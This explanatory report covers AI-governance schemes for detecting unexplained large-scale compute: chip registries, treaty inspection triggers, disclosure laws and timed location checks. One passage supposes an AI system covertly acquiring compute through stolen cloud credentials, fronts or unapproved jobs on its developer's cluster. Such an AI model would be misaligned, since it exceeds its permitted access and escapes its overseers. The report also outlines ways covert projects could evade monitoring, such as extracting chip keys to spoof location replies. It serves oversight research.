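# Unexplained large-scale compute use as a warning sign of dangerous AI development

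## What is unexplained large-scale compute, and why might it be a warning sign?

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. It is unexplained when evidence shows that it exists or is in use, but no declaration or accepted explanation covers it. A large unexplained amount might be a warning sign because building the most capable models takes so many chips, so much electricity and so many weeks of work that a developer who hides the purpose of the effort may still fail to hide the effort itself. Some writers on AI governance would therefore have large amounts of unexplained compute trigger an inspection or an emergency response.

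### Chips, data centers and training

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Running the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes little computation, but serving millions of users can occupy a great many chips, so a data center working at full load may be doing no training.

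Both kinds of work run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps in parallel. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the compute a model has used to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, a chip's FLOP per second is its speed. Analysts usually use Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard and express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power.

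Chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, so operators pack them close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a standard Nvidia rack, about two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors through rows of large chillers, which satellites can photograph. Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that serves OpenAI, will need about as much electricity as the population of Seattle, about $32 billion of buildings and equipment, and a few thousand construction workers. The plans for one Anthropic data center include 238 emergency diesel generators. Epoch AI concludes that a project on this scale is much harder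 to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was, so the popular comparison between the two is a poor one.

Large-scale compute leaves commercial traces as plain as its physical ones, because somebody has to buy the chips and few firms can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. That concentration is one of the board's five reasons for monitoring compute rather than data or algorithms. The others are that developers need compute, outsiders can detect it and measure it, and suppliers can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. According to the same brief, developers could evade this monitoring by smuggling chips or renting data center capacity in another country.

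### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, for one another or for a restart after a fault, so assume that they achieve 40% of that rate. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The cluster would draw roughly 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers, networking and cooling. For comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the xAI cluster that led the world in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. That is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 130 megawatts may be a little low.

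The table applies the same assumptions, and Colossus's hardware cost per chip, to runs of other sizes.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $0.1 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | $1 billion |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the example) | 100,000 | 130 MW | $3.5 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 190 MW | $5 billion |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. For example, 50,000 H100s would finish the same run in 200 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer training runs.

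The table's top row matters legally because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer. The example uses 35 times that much compute, and its cluster would cross the EU threshold within three days.

The worked example is hard to compare precisely with real frontier runs, because most developers keep their compute figures secret. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is the one behind xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the group estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*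 (2026), reported that these include models that advanced the frontier. The company's larger Fable 5.0 may be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that it took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, these figures suggest that a frontier model now takes between a little under 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the worked example toward the upper end.

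When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Nobody can do that for a model whose existence is secret, which is why the physical and commercial traces matter.

### Three kinds of gap

Chips can go missing after they are sold, so that nobody knows which building they are in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At Colossus's cost per chip, that would be around 85,000 chips, nearly as many as in the example cluster. We can't tell from a trade total whether the chips ended up in one hall or in several hundred server rooms. This matters greatly because scattered chips are of little use for a frontier run.

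An unexplained site is one whose location is known but whose purpose is not. For example, a building might have a 130-megawatt power supply and many chillers, but an owner who has declared no AI work. It may hold no AI chips at all. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute, even at data centers that companies have announced to the press.

The last kind of gap is unaccounted work, where an overseer knows the cluster or cloud account and its owner, but the recorded jobs account for less computation than the chips could have done. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s produces logs for 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the hundred days. The missing 10²⁶ FLOP may have gone to a hidden training run, but the chips may equally have achieved 29% of their peak rate instead of 40%. On a cluster of this size, one percentage point of utilization is almost 10²⁵ FLOP, so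 an honest disagreement about efficiency can involve as much compute as training a model that the EU regulates.

Known sites have also grown large enough to hide a training run like the one in the example. Epoch AI puts the planned capacity of Stargate Abilene at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and the run would use a twentieth of that for a hundred days. Only the operator's own records could reveal such a diversion. Some of that information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic.

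All three gaps depend on what owners have had to declare. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and news reports, but captured only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Most of the rest was missing because its owners had never published the details, not because they were hiding it. Where no law requires disclosure, almost everything is undeclared, so a gap means very little.

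### What may lie behind a gap

Large-scale compute use may be unexplained because a government is training a model in secret, in breach of an agreement or to get ahead of a rival. A company may be hiding a large training run from its regulator. It may also be hiding the run only from its competitors, which is common and usually legal.

A stranger possibility is that an AI system has obtained compute for itself by using stolen cloud credentials, renting machines through a front, or starting jobs on its developer's cluster without any employee's approval. Such a system would not need to train anything. With enough chips, it could run many copies of an existing model, and a test that detects only training would miss it.

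The remaining explanations are innocent, or at least lawful. Military and intelligence agencies run classified programs that their officials are not allowed to describe, even to an ally's inspectors. Clerks record a resold chip twice or fail to record a scrapped one, and meters drift. Ordinary commerce also accounts for a great deal of large-scale computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. It is therefore normal to find a big cluster that belongs to none of the well-known developers. It is also increasingly common, because the amount of new capacity that companies install each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

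The argument for treating unexplained compute as a warning sign works by elimination. Frontier training needs enough compute to leave traces, and owners with nothing to hide can account for theirs. Any large-scale use that remains unexplained after investigators have ruled out commercial uses, clerical errors and lawful secret projects therefore deserves alarm. The weakness of this approach is that ruling these out takes a lot of work and risks false alarms along the way.

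### Capacity is not intent

Even a perfectly measured gap would show only what someone could do with the unexplained compute. The same hundred thousand chips can train a general-purpose model, generate video or serve a chatbot, and the size of a training run is a poor guide to the harm the resulting model might do. Pistillo and colleagues favor compute thresholds, but only as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, because training compute does not track every risk. The UN board discusses tamper-detecting power meters that operators could fit to existing chips, but acknowledges that the meters could not show what the chips were computing.

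The other limit is that a given level of ability takes fewer operations over time, as researchers find better training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If those rates held, the ability that takes 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. That would require some 3,700 H100s drawing 5 megawatts for a hundred days, and would cost about $60 million instead of $3.5 billion. The paper concludes that an overseer must either watch a growing share of the world's chips or watch a very large share from the start.

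The estimate of threefold a year is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and for gains in ability at a fixed compute budget, and its estimates varied widely. Yearly gains at fixed compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale of ability, with a median near 0.4.

The savings also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the innovations it tested, combined, made very small language models about eight times more efficient than LSTM networks, an older design. By extrapolation, it estimated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer, now the dominant design, increased efficiency by a factor of 352 on its own. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives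 a hypothetical example in which a technique reduces the compute needed by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP and by three quarters at 10²⁵. A rate of progress measured on the largest clusters may therefore overstate the progress possible on a small hidden cluster.

Still, McCandlish's disclosure is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect covert projects by their size, because it concerns current models near the frontier rather than last year's abilities reproduced with less compute. McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent progress and expects the pace to rise as AI does more of the research. McCandlish continues to see compute as an important foundation, but a rule that covers only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. The company also believes that it trains more efficiently than its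 competitors, so a covert project without its methods might need much more compute.

On LessWrong, backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 did take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a newcomer who wanted to match it would still need 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take 29,000 H100s and 38 megawatts for a hundred days, an industrial project that would be hard to disguise. Another tenfold reduction would lower the requirement to 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which is less power than many ordinary data centers use.

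## Who proposes to act on it, and what would it set off?

Under the AI disclosure laws passed so far and the most detailed draft treaty, discovering unexplained compute would at most start an inquiry, and officials would then have to decide how to act on the findings. Some proposals allow much stronger responses, including sabotage and air strikes, but a government would have to choose to carry them out.

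A trigger is an observation that the parties agree in advance will set off a stated response. A complete trigger has five parts. For example, a treaty might let inspectors enter an unregistered site within a day if a technical agency confirms that the site draws 50 megawatts more than a typical factory of its kind. The power reading is the observation, the typical factory is the baseline, 50 megawatts is the threshold, the agency certifies the result, and the visit is the response. Without a baseline, the accused party can call the reading normal, and without a certifying body, the accuser decides whether the threshold has been met.

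### Designs for detection

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design that focuses on how to detect unexplained compute. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) At random moments, each AI chip's built-in software would pause the chip and store a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for the transcript that produced each one. They would also track sales from the few firms that make the chips, so they would know how many there were to choose from. Compute would be unexplained if no transcript accounted for a fingerprint, or if an owner could not produce a chip it had bought.

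Inspectors could check a small sample because a large training run occupies many chips. For a run that lasts a year, the number of checks needed over that year is

n ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q),

where p is the desired chance of catching the run and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating fingerprint. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a secret run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips worked at full efficiency, the run would need about 4% of them, and 95% of those would save a fingerprint in any given month. That makes q about 0.038, so a 90% chance of detection takes about 60 checks a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy fewer chips and take about 770. To catch a run of that size anywhere in a world stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates, would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

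Governments would choose the threshold, but the scheme reliably catches only training runs at least twice that size, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the threshold cannot show that the run exceeded it. A regulator, a rival government or an international agency could certify the result. The baseline would be incomplete, because Shavit knew of no simple way to tell chips that train AI from chips that model the climate, and would therefore exempt some chips from logging. Work on those chips would be unexplained, but that alone would not be a warning sign.

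Shavit leaves the response mostly open. A regulator could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company. A company's refusal to cooperate would be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Whoever writes the rules would have to decide what a government should do if it catches another government breaking them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared work in a known data center from work in a data center that the overseer does not know exists. The difference matters for a trigger because a known data center has an owner to question and its chips' capacity provides a baseline, whereas the overseer must find a hidden data center before it can question anyone.

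The paper, which concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months, proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, inspectors' interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But many of the technical devices do not exist yet, and sensors only cover buildings where someone has installed them. For now, the search for hidden data centers would depend mainly on the three layers that rely on people. The framework uses satellite images only as a supplement because they are less robust than the six layers.

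Some of the technology that verifies compliance could also switch chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They also observe that an overseer could presume a violation when a party refuses a check, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Either approach would make unexplained compute much easier to act on, because investigators can easily prove that an owner refused a check, even when they may be unable to prove what the chips were doing.

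### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete trigger comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft treaty would halt, possibly for decades, progress toward AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. By the draft's estimate, 100,000 H100s would pass the higher limit in under three hours. This estimate assumes that chips work faster than in the earlier worked example.

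The draft also regulates chips, because nobody can enforce those limits without knowing where the chips are. Each country must put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, into a facility that it declares to the treaty's technical body and opens to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work together on the same job, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by declaring one cluster as several smaller ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many, and because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

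Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of its clusters that lists the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, so a country can't explain a gap just by saying that some chips broke.

The legal baseline is therefore zero undeclared clusters after 120 days. In practice it would take longer to reach, because the draft's timetable for finding chips allows until the second year for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s. A small undeclared cluster discovered in the first year would breach the treaty but would not be unexpected.

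The legal threshold is also far below what a foreign government could detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times the limit. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. To find smaller clusters, other countries would depend heavily on sales records, the honesty of local authorities and whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

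If a foreign government discovers an undeclared cluster, the draft provides for steps including a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspect site at another party's demand.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A country raises a concern | Any party | None |
| The accused country acknowledges it | The accused | 36 hours |
| The accused country explains | The accused | 5 days |
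| The Executive Council orders a challenge inspection | All Council members, by consensus | None |
| Inspectors enter the site | The accused must admit them | 24 hours after the order |
| The Council finds a violation and chooses a response | All Council members, by consensus | None |
| A country sabotages, seizes or attacks the site | Any party with credible evidence of work toward superintelligence | None |

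The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. After a finding, the Council "may" demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions, but it doesn't have to do anything. The accused country also has a say in who the inspectors are, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Scher and colleagues defend the two countries' central role by arguing that no agreement would be viable without both. They are probably right, but that role makes the trigger weakest against the two governments most able to run a large covert project.

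The process is also slow compared with the computing. If the accuser waits five days for an explanation and the Council then votes at once, inspectors enter on the sixth day. By then, at the rate the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some fifty times the legal limit. A country can request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, but the final 24 hours alone would be enough for a run more than eight times the limit.

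The last step in the table does not depend on the others. Under the draft, a country with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, if they are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The Council reviews them only afterwards. The draft could therefore allow the United States to attack a Chinese data center that American inspectors could not enter without China's consent.

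The draft protects the building by requiring an attacker to have credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence. It presumes such an aim only when somebody breaks the limits on training, not merely because a cluster is undeclared. A government that found 100,000 secret chips would still have to show what they were for, which is hard to do from outside. If the other side vetoed an inspection, the government would have to drop the matter, start with sanctions or act on an inference.

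The draft comes closest to an automatic consequence at declared sites. If the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what a set of declared chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The owner bears the burden of proof, so nobody has to demonstrate a violation. Even this rule depends on a judgment by officials, and either member of the Council can veto it. The rule also gives owners an incentive to hide chips, because an owner who declares chips and cannot explain their work must switch them off immediately, while one who hides them faces only the slower procedure in the table.

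### Plan A

A different approach is to assume that some cheating will succeed and design the deal to survive it. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The group calls the deal Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, gives the fullest short account of how the deal would work. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips by ordering the few companies that design or make them to sell only to licensed customers, and by stationing auditors in the factories. They would then count the existing chips, starting with the giant data centers and tracing the rest through the makers' customer records. Finally, they would move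 almost all the chips into licensed data centers called whitesites, where each country's auditors could use monitoring equipment to check the other country's work. That equipment is one or two years from being ready.

Inside the whitesites, companies would continue to train models, up to a limit on ability that both governments would raise together. Other countries would join with little say in the rules, in return for data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth. In the scenario, all AI research would also be public, which would let the auditors compare it with the work they see.

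Plan A treats missing chips differently from the draft treaty. It assumes that each side will hide a small share of its chips, an estimated 1.5%, and use them for the most dangerous project it can. *Additional research for plan a*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such a project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, by which time the two governments should have got what they want from the deal. On this reasoning, a little unexplained compute is expected, and only a larger amount should cause alarm. The post reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and calls for more ways to prevent, deter or detect them.

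The scenario describes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's chips if it catches the other cheating on a large scale. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and deliberately leave them vulnerable. The threat would deter cheating only if each government believed the other would carry it out.

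Friedman objects that vulnerable data centers could make a crisis worse. Enough nuclear weapons survive a first strike to allow retaliation, so a government can wait and check whether a warning is real. The owner of a data center that an enemy can destroy at any moment has no such time, and a false alarm could start the destruction that the threat was supposed to prevent. Friedman also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to their roles. False alarms are a particular danger with unexplained compute, because the auditors at the whitesites could quickly resolve doubts about declared chips but could say very little about a suspicious building elsewhere.

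Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of deterrence that doesn't rely on a treaty. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, either by degrading its training runs or by damaging its data centers. However, MAIM lacks a dependable observation to trigger this response. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the theory depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. The American think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute, which would provide some of that information without China's cooperation.

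So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than any of this. Stan (2026) reported their agreement in September in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Either government could presumably use the channel to ask about a data center that worried it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments.

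### Disclosure laws

The main AI laws rely on developers to report on themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

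These three laws have precise thresholds for action, a regulator to apply them and penalties for violations, but they don't provide for independent observation of compute use. None of them creates a chip registry or requires a regulator to compare a developer's reports with its electricity use, so there is no baseline for detecting a discrepancy.

If a company secretly trained a general-purpose model for the European market on the 100,000 H100s of the worked example, it would break its duty to notify the Commission within days, but the Commission would have to learn of the run from somebody else. An employee might report it, since the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, as Scher and colleagues point out. The Commission could then demand documents, evaluate the model, and fine the company.

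Those powers apply to a model and the company that provides it. If the same employee reported only a warehouse full of chips, without knowing what they were computing, the Commission would first have to find out whether there was a model. A company that only owned the chips and rented them out would have had no training run to report under any of the three laws.

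## Can chip records show that chips are missing?

Chip records can show that chips are missing if someone compares what a buyer received with what inspectors find in the buyer's buildings. The records rarely show where the missing chips went, and large stocks of chips are not in any record that an overseer could use. Smuggling to China gives an indication of how much goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged.

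### From the factory to the server hall

An AI chip starts as one of several dozen identical rectangles on a silicon wafer. The manufacturer tests each one and knows how many work. A packaging plant mounts the working ones beside stacks of fast memory, and a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the finished chips into machines. A machine may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that installs it. Every step leaves a record, but different businesses hold the records.

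| Step | Typical record | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed, working chips per wafer | Manufacturer, chip designer | The customer is a front, or good chips go down as scrap |
| Packaging | Memory used, serial numbers | Packaging plant, chip designer | Losses between plants |
| Server assembly | Chip serial numbers in each server | Server maker | The buyer is a front |
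| Distribution and resale | Invoices, export licenses, customs forms | Each trader, each country's customs service | False descriptions; each trader sees only its own sale |
| Installation | Inventory, network and power logs | Data center operator | The operator later moves or sells the chips |

A chip registry would join these records into one history for each chip. The factory is the easiest place to start, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and auditors there could count most of the new supply. Auditors could check that count by also counting memory stacks, since each H100 needs five working stacks and a handful of companies make nearly all of the world's memory of this kind.

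In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. These data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so an overseer might find several unremarkable buildings and not realize they are part of the same project. The overseer would first locate the chips, either by monitoring factories or by checking owners' reports in person, and then use security cameras or devices on the chips to detect any that are moved.

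Chips get harder to keep count of each time they are sold. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. Nobody could do that for millions of chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in an interview in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that chip designers often do not sell to the final user, so every sale along the way is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of the chips that American companies sell abroad also never pass through the United States, where American police and customs officers could stop them.

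Chip records can count every chip correctly and still list the wrong owner, because the manufacturer may not know who its real customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

Chips made in Chinese factories are a larger gap, since no foreign auditor counts them. Legal imports are a problem too. Between 2024 and April 2025, Chinese buyers imported H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with export controls. Together, these chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Sales totals exist for them, but no rule required their owners to report where they installed them. A new registry would have to rely on the owners' reports or send inspectors.

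Some chips have an owner but are not installed in a data center. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed large-scale imports. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so in computing power this stockpile is almost as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all the smuggling to date. If a registry listed only working data centers, all of these chips would appear to be missing.

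The clearest public example of a gap in chip records concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Because most of the other 50,000 seem to be newer models, Epoch AI estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100s, slightly more than the cluster in the worked example. Whether they went to China is still disputed. Finding the gap required two independent records, one of imports and one of chips on site, because either alone would have looked normal.

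### Timing a chip's reply

A physical count is out of date as soon as the inspector leaves. Epoch AI lists 2,400 chips from a single broker as diverted to China, although the order was big enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. Location verification would let an overseer repeat the check remotely, as often as it liked. The version with the most support relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

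1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

If t is the time between question and answer, and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

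d = v × t / 2.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of 100 kilometers. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. That rules out China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler with a faster connection could extend the limit to at most 1,500 kilometers, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

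The method proves only that the chip is not in China, not that it is in Singapore. A slower reply of 50 milliseconds would show only that the chip is within 5,000 kilometers of the server, so it could be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, or near the server on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since network traffic can only delay a signal. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

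The test works best far from a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out a Chinese location only if the chip replied within 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary delays in the chip and the network could take up much of that time. This matters because Vietnam is one of the countries through which traders have sent restricted chips to China.

GPS satellite navigation is far more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that it is a poor choice for data centers because satellite signals are weak indoors. GPS is also easier to fool than timed replies, because an owner can imitate satellite signals but can't make a distant chip reply sooner than the speed of light allows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges timed replies precise enough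 for export controls and recommends pairing them with a central chip registry. The institute estimates that setting up such a system would cost under $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that chips would need only an update to their firmware (built-in software), not new hardware.

The secret key is the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could install a small computer near the server and have it answer for a chip that was in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, which an owner cannot copy as easily as a key. The prototype recognized up to 100% of the GPUs it had measured before, but only in small tests. Nobody has shown that the method would work on a million chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

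A smuggler could more simply disconnect the chips from the internet. The overseer would then get no reply, but chips also fail to reply when they are broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall. Timed replies can therefore quickly clear honest owners whose chips reply, and leave a list of chips whose owners need to explain the missing replies. The list would be useful only if most chips were on the system and most owners answered.

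### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four standards. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

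Simulations of more than 10 million scenarios estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more than timed replies in any scenario. This is strong evidence about which method to choose, but a government can't use it to predict how many chips it would catch, because that depends on how much smuggling there is and how hard smugglers try to avoid detection.

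Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies have "serious limitations" and that their effect on deterrence is unknowable. The CSET researchers expect the checks to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend money getting around them. They would follow up with physical inspections. This suggests that a failed location check should trigger a site inspection, but it is too weak as evidence to justify anything harsher.

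### What companies and governments require

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so an honest neocloud has no reason to refuse it over price.

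The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs so far. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if all the covered GPUs were Nvidia's newest, they would make up only about 1% of that total. The new requirement will raise the share, and it applies to a kind of company that has featured in the largest allegations. It does not cover chips owned by other kinds of customers or made by Nvidia's competitors.

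A new Commerce Department rule adds another set of records. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported in November that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. To get a license, an exporter must identify the buyer to the government before shipping the chips.

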